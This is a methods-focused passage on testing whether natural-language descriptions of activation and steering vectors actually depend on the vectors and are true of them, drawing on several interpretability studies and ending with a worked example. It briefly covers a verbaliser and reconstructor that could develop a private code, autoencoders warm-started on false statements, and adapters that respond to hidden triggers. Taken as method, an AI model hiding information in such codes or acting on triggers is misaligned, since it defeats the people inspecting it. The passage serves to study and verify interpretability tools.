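The Activation Difference Lens does not need a model trained to describe activations. Minder and colleagues run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then average the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions. They project these averages onto the vocabulary, inject them into a Patchscopes prompt and use them to steer the fine-tuned model. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without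 the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The choice of original model made little difference here. For some models that had learned false facts, the researchers used the version from before chat training as the original model instead of the chat model. The difference then also included everything chat training had changed, but the agent did about equally well. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves an unnaturally strong trace, so the method may do worse on models with more varied training.

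Brzozowski and colleagues got better results by subtracting the original model's logits than by steering with activation differences, though not on the task of describing a vector.

One could also use both subtractions, injecting a difference between activations and then contrasting the logits with those from a pass with nothing injected. This might help in a case like one from Minder and colleagues, who injected a difference into a Qwen2.5 model trained on a cat lover's number sequences, using a prompt that repeats words on either side of an arrow. The model's most likely next token was another arrow, at 95 per cent, and "cat" came fifth, at about 0.3 per cent. A pass without the difference would probably favour the arrow as well, so a contrast could raise "cat" relative to the arrow. A plausibility cutoff of 0.1 would prevent this by discarding every token with a probability below 9.5 per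 cent.

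## Does the text depend on the vector?

The same vector can get very different descriptions depending on the request, the baseline and the contrast strength, so a description may depend more on those choices than on the vector. One way to test this is to change the vector and keep everything else the same. If the text hardly changes, the vector had little effect on it, even if the description sounds apt.

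### Where the words can come from

The request can supply the answer by itself. Li and colleagues took activations from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and asked for the official currency. When the request stated that the currency "must be" the shekel, the model they had trained to describe activations answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the request tentatively suggested the forint, the model corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. Patchscopes gave wrong answers even with neutral wording. Its answer was the UAE dirham when the request mentioned an "official currency", the peso for a "monetary unit" and the Dominican peso for a direct question. Each answer was fluent and specific, so trying only one of these wordings would not have revealed the problem.

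A request can also presuppose that there is something to describe. The natural language autoencoders that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested are prompted to give the "semantic content" of a vector in two or three snippets, with no option to say that the vector has none.

The baseline can also add words to a description. A control vector that made "helpful" less likely in the baseline pass was enough to put that word at the top of the cat vector's description. Replacing the cat vector with a random one might well have produced "helpful" too, which would have revealed that the word came from the baseline.

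A high α can turn noise into a description. Suppose a random vector shifts the logits of 50 candidate words by small, unrelated amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The word with the largest increase will typically gain about 0.67. At α = 10, the contrast multiplies that word's weight by about 800 relative to a word whose logit did not change. The resulting text could look specific, and another random vector would produce a different text that looked just as specific.

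Even when contrastive decoding improves a text, the contrast may not be the reason. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* tested this on models that write captions for pictures, by replacing the difference between the two passes with random numbers of the same average and spread while keeping the plausibility cutoff. The captions scored as well as before or better. Most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to the contrast came from the cutoff, which makes sampling behave more like always picking the top token. This result may not carry over to optimised vectors, which may produce a more informative difference than a blurred picture does. Checking takes only two more decoding runs, one with the cutoff on and α at zero, and one with random numbers in place of the difference.

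Researchers also choose which outputs to report, and reporting only the best of many can make chance look like success. If each output has a 1 per cent chance of being correct by luck, the chance that at least one of 32 is correct is 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5 per cent.

Having another model make the selection doesn't remove the problem. Brzozowski and colleagues used a language model to summarise their contrastive texts, and graded each summary three times. Of the 20 combinations of model and facts, 16 averaged at least 4 out of 5 with their usual summarising model, and all 20 did with a different one. They conclude that their first figure was conservative, which may be right, but the choice of summariser evidently affects the score, and grading each summary three times doesn't measure by how much.

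### A description with and without the soft prompt

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* included a control for SOFT2HARD, its procedure for turning object-detecting soft prompts into written instructions. The model wrote one set of instructions with the soft prompts and another without them, and the researchers then tested both sets, without soft prompts, on new pictures.

The score is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough, and the score averages over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent. These are the averages for 20 datasets:

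| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Class names, no description | 10.8 |
| Description written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Description written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

Without the second row, one would conclude that the description had recovered

(12.5 − 10.8) / (14.7 − 10.8) = 1.7 / 3.9 ≈ 44 per cent

of the soft prompt's benefit. But a description written without the soft prompt recovers 36 per cent, so only about 8 percentage points can come from the vectors. (The 14.7 is slightly generous, because the researchers used the test pictures to choose between two positions for the soft prompt. With one position for every dataset, the score was 14.2.)

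Even the remaining 0.3 points may be noise. Descriptions written with the soft prompt did better on ten datasets, by 1.9 points on average, and worse on the other ten, by 1.4. These are single runs, and the researchers advise treating a difference of less than about 1 point on any one dataset as a tie. When they retrained the soft prompt for lacrosse pictures from two other random seeds, the soft prompt's own score fell from 24.1 to 11.0 and 13.2. Retesting the original vectors hardly changed the result. Descriptions of the retrained soft prompts would help show whether the 0.3-point difference is real.

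Texts can differ even when their scores are close. In the published examples, descriptions written with the soft prompt include finer details of the objects, so the vectors probably did affect the words, but the extra detail made little difference to detection on average. A control based only on a task score can miss this kind of dependence, so it makes sense to compare the texts as well.

The same researchers ran a smaller experiment that works as an informal swap control. They trained four soft prompts, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them, with no instruction in words. When they asked the model about the vectors alone, it wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts for both tasks. Looking up the nearest vocabulary token was no better, since it gave the same rare musical symbol for all 40 vectors.

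The descriptions improved when the request put two numbers after the vectors, as in training. For one of the addition prompts, the model now wrote "What is the sum of the two numbers", and for a multiplication prompt it wrote "Multiply 53 by 93." The first answer is weak evidence by itself, because a sum is a fair guess for any pair of numbers. But guessing from the numbers alone would not explain why the model switched to multiplication when the vectors changed.

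### Knowledge from the describing model

In the arithmetic experiment, the same model used the vectors and described them. When one model uses the vectors and another describes them, the describing model may have knowledge that the other lacks. Li and colleagues asked whether descriptions convey privileged information, which can be obtained from a model's activations but not from its input text.

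A second experiment suggested why a model that saw only the text had matched the trained describing model on a common test. The researchers trained another model to reconstruct a text from the activations that the text had produced. Given all the activations at one layer, this model recovered the text almost word for word. An ordinary model that read these reconstructions named the right currency 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the trained describing model. Success on such a test may therefore mean only that the describing model recovered the text and answered from general knowledge.

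A model could only roughly reconstruct text from a single activation. It turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the date and grammar but filling in a famous stadium. A model that describes a single optimised vector could fill gaps in the same way.

For a harder test, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 on about 36,000 made-up biographies and interviews containing these facts. They then gave that copy's activations for "My name is", followed by a person's name, to a describing model that had not been trained on these texts. The describing model had to supply the facts about that person.

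The researchers made three versions of the data and taught a separate copy for each. In the first, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and he came from France. The third used invented words throughout, including a country called Veloria. These are the percentages of countries that each method named correctly:

| Facts taught | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained describing model |
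|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Invented words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained describing model apparently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name, so the 72 per cent is weak evidence that it read the taught model's knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested it on people whose facts had been shuffled so that they no longer matched the names. When they marked those answers against the original facts, which the taught model had never learned, the describing model was right 94 per cent of the time.

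The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The taught model could recall 50 to 92 per cent of the invented facts, depending on the category, but its activations for a name might not contain that person's favourite food. In a larger version of the data, a simple classifier trained on such activations picked the right fact from at most ten options 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The activations may therefore have contained some of the information, but probably not much.

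Patchscopes did better on some of the shuffled facts, scoring 24 per cent on sports and 27 per cent on board games. But it again had one attempt per layer. Li and colleagues gave the same number of attempts to a model that received no activations, and it scored 19 per cent on both. Most of the apparent success could therefore have come from the number of guesses.

The Patchscopes scores also changed for a reason unrelated to the vectors. The average on the common test was 0.38 when the researchers ran the injections in parallel on separate GPUs, and 0.49 when they later ran them one after another. They attributed the rise to non-determinism, meaning that the same computation doesn't always give the same result. But all six categories improved, by 6 to 14 percentage points, which random variation would rarely cause, so something systematic may have differed between the two set-ups. Whatever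 the cause, comparing a real vector with its controls is reliable only if they all go through the same code in the same way.

### A control procedure

For a contrastive description of an optimised vector, the controls could go like this:

1. Fix the request, the baseline, α, the cutoff, the layer and the sampling settings. Decide how many texts to generate for each vector and how to score them.
2. Generate several texts from the real vector.
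3. Do the same with copies retrained from other starting points, with vectors trained for other tasks, and with random vectors of the same length.
4. Remove the labels, shuffle the texts and have a judge match them to the vectors without knowing which is which.

No published study appears to have done all this, but the parts are familiar from neighbouring work.

The random vectors give a simple significance test. Suppose the judge rates how well each text fits the goal of the optimisation, and the real vector's text beats those of all 19 random vectors. If the real vector were no different from the others as far as the score is concerned, each of the 20 would be equally likely to come first. The probability of the real one doing so by luck is

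p = 1/20 = 0.05

More generally, if k of n random vectors score at least as high as the real one, p = (k + 1)/(n + 1). If two of 19 random vectors do so, p rises to 3/20, or 0.15. A p of 0.01 requires at least 99 random vectors.

This test only works if the researcher fixes the score and settings beforehand. If a vector contributes nothing, a researcher who tries five independent scores at the 5 per cent significance level and reports the best has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, chance of finding a "significant" result. Trying several values of α until the description looks good also makes a false positive more likely. To avoid this, the researcher can tune α on other vectors first and then keep it fixed.

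A single random vector is a poor control, because random vectors can themselves have noticeable effects. *GEMS* (2026) used random vectors from three seeds to check whether steering had raised the probability of certain groups of words, such as utilitarian vocabulary. Each combination of seed, scenario and word group had 50 trials, and the share of trials in which the probability rose varied from 10 to 76 per cent. If every trial had been a coin toss, nearly all the shares would have fallen between 36 and 64 per cent. A researcher using only one random vector could have picked one that made almost any steering vector look good or bad by comparison.

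Beating random vectors is still a weak test, since most random directions have little effect on a model. Vectors trained for other tasks are a better comparison, because they have been through the same optimisation and should disturb the model in similar ways. If the judge must match five texts to five training goals, guessing gets all five right 1 time in 120. It gets at least three right 11 times in 120, or about 9 per cent of the time, so three correct matches are only weak evidence that the texts depend on the vectors.

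No training goal distinguishes one MELBO vector from another, so the judge has to compare descriptions with each other. One could show the judge a description and five others, one of which comes from the same vector as the first. A judge that guessed would be right one time in five. Over ten trials, each with fresh vectors, it would get five or more right only about 3 per cent of the time.

Retraining the vector several times helps to separate what the training reliably produces from the peculiarities of one run. If the retrained copies receive similar descriptions and vectors for other tasks don't, the text probably reflects something that training puts into every copy. If the copies receive different descriptions, the vectors themselves may differ, because gradient descent can reach different solutions to the same problem, or the differences may be sampling noise. Generating several texts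 per vector helps to distinguish these explanations. If the texts from each copy agree with one another but differ from those of the other copies, they probably reflect real differences between the vectors. If even the texts from a single copy have nothing in common, sampling noise is the likelier explanation.

A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* addressed this for image models by building an artificial adjustment that did exactly what the contrast was supposed to do, then adding it at smaller and smaller strengths to find the weakest effect the test could detect. For descriptions, one could replace the soft prompt with the word embeddings of a real instruction and gradually mix in noise. If the judge can't tell the text for the clean instruction from the texts for random vectors,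 the same result for an unknown vector means very little.

### Dependence without accuracy

Passing these controls shows that changing the vector changes the text in a consistent way, but the text can still be wrong. For example, a model could describe every cat vector as "dogs" and every dog vector as "cats". Its descriptions would depend completely on the vectors, and a judge who groups texts by vector would get a perfect score.

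Pairing texts with training goals would catch that error, but how much else it catches depends on how different the goals are. "Something about animals" is enough to identify the cat vector if the other four vectors concern arithmetic, tax law, Spanish and chess, but not if they concern dogs, owls, eagles and wolves. Even if the judge pairs every text correctly, some details in the texts could be wrong, because the judge only needs enough information to tell the goals apart.

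The shuffled biographies show how this could happen. If the activations for Mohammad Aziz lead to "Pakistan" and those for someone with a French name lead to "France", the answers depend on the activations and would easily beat those from random vectors. But "Pakistan" is still wrong as a report of what the taught model had learned about Mohammad Aziz.

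## Is the text true of the vector?

Li and colleagues knew that "Pakistan" was wrong because they had themselves chosen the facts in the biographies. Nobody has the correct answer for an unknown optimised vector, so researchers have to test its description indirectly. They can give the model the description as an instruction and see whether it behaves as it did with the vector. They can also try the same decoder on a vector whose concept they already know, or try to rebuild the original vector from the description alone.

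### Replacing the vector with its description

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained embeddings for made-up words in Gemma 3 4B and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did this for seven qualities, such as flattery and brevity, with 2,100 examples each. Each training prompt ended with a request like "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and was paired with a response that had that quality. Because each optimised vector is a word embedding, it is easy to ask the model what the word means.

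Plug-in evaluation checks a description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring its effect. The score is the share of the gap the description closes between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training data.

The researchers first tried it informally on a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, Gemma offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" did shorten Gemma's responses, even though the word looks like a mistake. A tiramisu recipe became little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65 per cent of the gap between 42.9 and 1.2.

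A person checking descriptions for plausibility would probably have rejected "lack". However, the word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, and Gemini had never received the vector, so "lack" evidently shortens answers by itself. The test shows that the word and the vector have a similar effect, but it doesn't prove that the vector carries the idea of lack.

For longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues used a questionnaire of twelve requests, such as describing the responses that the new word calls for or planning one. They put almost the same questions to Gemma without the new word, then had Gemini turn both sets of answers into a single instruction. The second set plays the part of a baseline pass, except that Gemini compares finished answers where contrastive decoding would subtract logits. These are the shares of the gap closed, in per cent:

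| Quality of the answers | Trained word | Instruction from the questionnaire | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The instructions did nearly as well as the vectors on average, which is impressive for a model that never saw a description of the qualities in training. But a high score doesn't show that an instruction describes the vector accurately. For wrong answers, the instruction scored 127 per cent, which means it closed more of the gap than the vector did. It included requests for a random word or "a random string of characters". The score measures only how wrong a judge model finds the answers, so gibberish can do as well as a confident factual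 error, and an instruction can score well while describing a different way of being wrong.

A description of the vector's starting point can also partly pass the test. The word for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", which look like leftovers from that starting point. Yet "precise" closed 48 per cent of the gap, presumably because precise answers tend to be short, and "accurate" closed 27 per cent. The starting word should therefore be scored too, so that a description gets credit only for what it adds.

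The failure on "like" has a different cause. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the vector made Gemma use "like" more often in its questionnaire answers, and that Gemini picked up the habit from those answers although Gemma never described it. An accurate description can also score low if the model is bad at following it. A small model told to use "like" for one word out of eleven might not manage it.

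A stricter test would compare the model's whole set of next-token probabilities instead of one chosen quality. If s is the description, v the vector and D the divergence from the discussion of SALVE, the share of the vector's effect that the description reproduces is

1 − E[ D(p(· | x, v) ‖ p(· | x, s)) ] / E[ D(p(· | x, v) ‖ p(· | x)) ]

averaged over prompts and partial answers x. If the divergence is 0.5 with no instruction and 0.2 with the description, the share is 60 per cent. SALVE's loss compares a text with the training data, but this measure compares it with the vector, so it would also work for MELBO vectors, which have no set of correct responses. It still covers only the prompts that someone thought to include. A vector that makes the model reply in Dutch to questions about weddings would look harmless on a test about arithmetic.

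### Planting a known concept

A plug-in test checks a single description. One can also test the decoder that wrote it by inserting a known concept and checking whether the decoder finds it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with the steering vectors for its list of concepts. Dropping xylophones from the list was a sensible precaution, because missing a concept is the decoder's error only if the concept was successfully inserted.

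They ran Qwen3-8B on 48 educational web documents and changed the activation h at every position of layer 12:

h ← h + αmv

Here v is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α is a steering strength, usually 1. The model then processed the altered activations as usual, and the autoencoder described the resulting activations at a later layer. A judge model decided whether each description was noticeably about the concept. A single incidental use of a common word did not count. The decoder's steering sensitivity is the share of descriptions that passed.

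A miss in this test can have more than one cause. The basic autoencoder found the planted concepts more reliably in activations from layers 12 and 18 than in those from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. The layers in between had probably weakened the concept or changed its form. Someone who tested only layer 24 would have underestimated what the decoder can read.

The test also showed that accuracy about the document can conflict with accuracy about the activation. In a final phase of training, a judge rewarded claims that matched the document and penalised claims that contradicted it. The descriptions became more accurate about the documents, but steering sensitivity fell. This makes sense because a planted concept isn't in the document. If someone plants "bread" while the model reads about tax, "this concerns bread" is true of the activation but false of the text, so a decoder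 that has learned to avoid claims the text doesn't support may leave it out.

For contrastive decoding, the planted vectors should go through the same request, baseline, contrast strength and cutoff as the unknown one. False alarms matter as much as hits. Suppose the decoder mentions cats for 16 of 20 cat vectors but also for 6 of 20 unrelated ones, and that one unknown vector in ten concerns cats. When a description mentions cats, the probability that the vector does too is

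(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23 per cent

so a decoder with an 80 per cent success rate would still be wrong most of the time it mentioned cats.

Planted tests provide the least evidence about the vectors that most need describing. Researchers plant concepts they have words for, usually by using differences between activations recorded on different texts. A decoder may describe those vectors accurately but fail on an optimised vector that puts the model in a state no text produces. Vectors trained towards known goals would be more like these optimised vectors, though they may also encode things unrelated to their goals.

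### Rebuilding the vector from the text

If a description captured everything in a vector, one should be able to recover the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned this idea into a training method at Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation h, and another, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ(z) from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

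L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets it down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, which can't yet do either job. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking at the end of each, and both copies were fine-tuned on these guesses. This fine-tuning gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser more when the reconstructor gets closer to the activation, which raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

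This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could in principle learn a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the wording, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But these changes preserve any false claims in the descriptions, so the tests can't rule out a code made of false claims.

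The descriptions often contained false claims. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok as a source, though the passage did not mention it. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, but this check isn't available for a single optimised vector, which has no neighbours.

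Editing a description gives better evidence than the FVE does. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end its rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, then turned both versions back into vectors and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead.

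The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. The model was asked for an odd number, with a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering along the difference made odd numbers much more common. A random vector was less effective. But small changes to the prompt could also reverse the original behaviour.

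### An autoencoder that started with false statements

Later in 2026, experimenters tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the warm start. In one version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that never changes takes up space that could hold information about the activation.

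False statements were much harder to remove. For another version, the experimenters asked Claude to write nonsense that was related to each text but untrue. At first these statements were far less useful to the reconstructor, with an FVE of 0.33 compared with 0.61 for ordinary guesses. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap:

| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Claims judged plausible after warm start | Claims judged plausible at the end |
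|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A judge model found 99.3 per cent of the second autoencoder's claims implausible, although that autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the control. The control's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved, and by the end 92.4 per cent of them were also implausible.

The experimenters offer two explanations. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false statements, and this may be enough for a decent reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the texts in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. For a passage about exercise equipment, for example, the autoencoder got the theme right but invented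 a book about exercise.

"Implausible" here means the claim didn't fit the source text. The judge had no list of what the activation contained, because no such list exists. An activation can carry an expectation about what comes next, a misreading, or a planted concept like the bread, and a correct report of any of these could look implausible next to the text. The 99.3 per cent is therefore not a measured rate of false claims about activations.

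It is very unlikely, though, that a method that began with deliberate falsehoods ended up with mostly hidden truths. The two autoencoders also gave conflicting accounts of the same activations. At least one account must be wrong in each conflict, and the FVEs are too close to show which. These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes judged plausible. Its FVE was only 0.61, so better reconstruction doesn't mean more believable text across different models either.

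Optimised vectors add further problems. The reconstructor has learned to produce ordinary activations, so it may never output anything close to an unusual vector, however good the description. Training also rescales every activation to the same length, discarding the original length, which determines whether a MELBO vector has any effect. The description "writes code" is true of all 800 perpendicular vectors that a separate search produced from a MELBO vector, but nearly all of them would fail the test. Given that description, a reconstructor outputs one vector, and few of the 800 can point anywhere near it.

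### Scoring candidates separately

In contrastive decoding, the same probabilities generate a description and recommend it. A method called Concept Lens separates the two. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe how it reads phrases from an activation:

1. List the tokens that the activation favours, using a projection onto the vocabulary that allows for the average effect of later layers. One token might be "black".
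2. Have the model complete each token into a phrase, with the original prompt as context. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. For each phrase, run the model on a text that asks it to remember the phrase and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Record the activations over the Paris sentence and subtract their usual values, leaving a vector for the phrase.
4. Rank the phrases by how closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation.

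The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, and step 4 gives a phrase no credit for being easy to generate. The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts where a model has to work out an unstated idea on the way to its answer, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". Averaged over five models, the right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6 or 54.5 per cent of prompts, depending on the projection used in step 1. The figure for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list was 21.7 per cent. A phrase counted if it reached the top ten at any of several layers, so the method had more than one chance on each prompt.

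A major difficulty was getting the right phrase onto the candidate list in steps 1 and 2. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and projection, compared with 23.1 to 61.9 per cent without this help. The scoring seems to work well when the right phrase is on the list, but it still ranks some phrase first when the right one is missing.

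Contrastive decoding could supply the candidates. If a word appeared in the description because of an odd baseline, it would have no advantage in step 4. However, step 2 uses the original prompt to help complete phrases, and an optimised vector wouldn't have one. Comparing directions has the same problem with the 800 code vectors.

### Texts that activate the vector

One can also ask for an example instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that make the original model's activations point along a given vector. The score for a text x is

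s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. The original model reads the text with nothing injected, so anyone with the model can check the score by running it once. No reconstructor or judge is involved.

The score is objective, but someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. To measure whether this is possible, the researchers gave eight texts to a judge model, which had to pick the vector's concept from ten options. They used 334 recorded vectors and, unusually, 119 vectors trained by optimisation to produce behaviours such as expressing a particular attitude. These are the percentages of correct choices:

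| What the judge read | Recorded vectors | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of the vector's top ten tokens | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Closest passages in a 10-million-token corpus | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary output of the model with the vector added | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Texts from an untrained copy | 19.5 | 13.2 |
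| Texts written for a different vector | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so both trained readers clearly got information from the optimised vectors. This is the most direct evidence so far that text can identify what an optimised vector is for. But the judge did just as well by reading what the steered model wrote, so the trained readers were not needed for vectors with such visible effects. They would be more useful for a vector whose effect appears only on prompts that nobody has tried.

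The method also has trouble with arbitrary content. De Schamphelaere and colleagues extracted vectors from small fine-tuned adapters that responded to a trigger. When the trigger was a word such as "violin", 69 per cent of the texts generated using the better of each vector's two signs named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. A text with a high score activates the vector, but adding the vector may not make the model produce such text.

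### A worked verdict

Suppose an optimiser has found a vector that makes a model answer in one or two sentences, and contrastive decoding produces the description "Answers briefly, in the voice of an old sailor". The numbers below are invented.

The model normally writes 20 sentences. With the vector it writes 2, and with the description as an instruction it writes 3.8. Measured against the vector, the description closes (20 − 3.8) / (20 − 2), or 90 per cent, of the gap. Taken as a whole, it passes. But it makes two claims, and testing them separately gives a different picture:

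| Test | "Answers briefly" | "In the voice of an old sailor" |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in length closed by this half alone | 90% | 2% |
| Answers with nautical language, vector present | – | 1 of 100 |
| Answers with nautical language, this half as the instruction | – | 85 of 100 |
| Decoder makes the claim for vectors trained for it | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Decoder makes the claim for unrelated vectors | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
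| Cosine with the vector rebuilt from this half | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The description should not mention a sailor. It predicts nautical language that the vector almost never produces, and the decoder mentions sailors for a third of unrelated vectors, so the phrase probably comes from the decoding method. A plug-in test that measured only length would have missed this, because mentioning the sailor did not lower the score.

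The evidence supports the description "answers briefly". It reproduces most of the effect on answer length, and the decoder produces it eight times as often for vectors trained to shorten answers as for others. The rebuilt vector has a cosine of only 0.30 with the original, so it can account for at most 9 per cent (0.30²) of the original's squared norm. This leaves most of the vector unexplained, but it doesn't refute the description, because many different vectors could shorten answers.

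The vector also has an important effect that the text doesn't explain. On 50 medical questions where the model normally recommends seeing a doctor, it drops the advice 45 times with the vector but only 12 times when told to answer briefly, so brevity alone doesn't account for the missing advice. A fair description would be "shortens answers and often removes advice to see a doctor", though the second half came from testing the model rather than decoding the vector.
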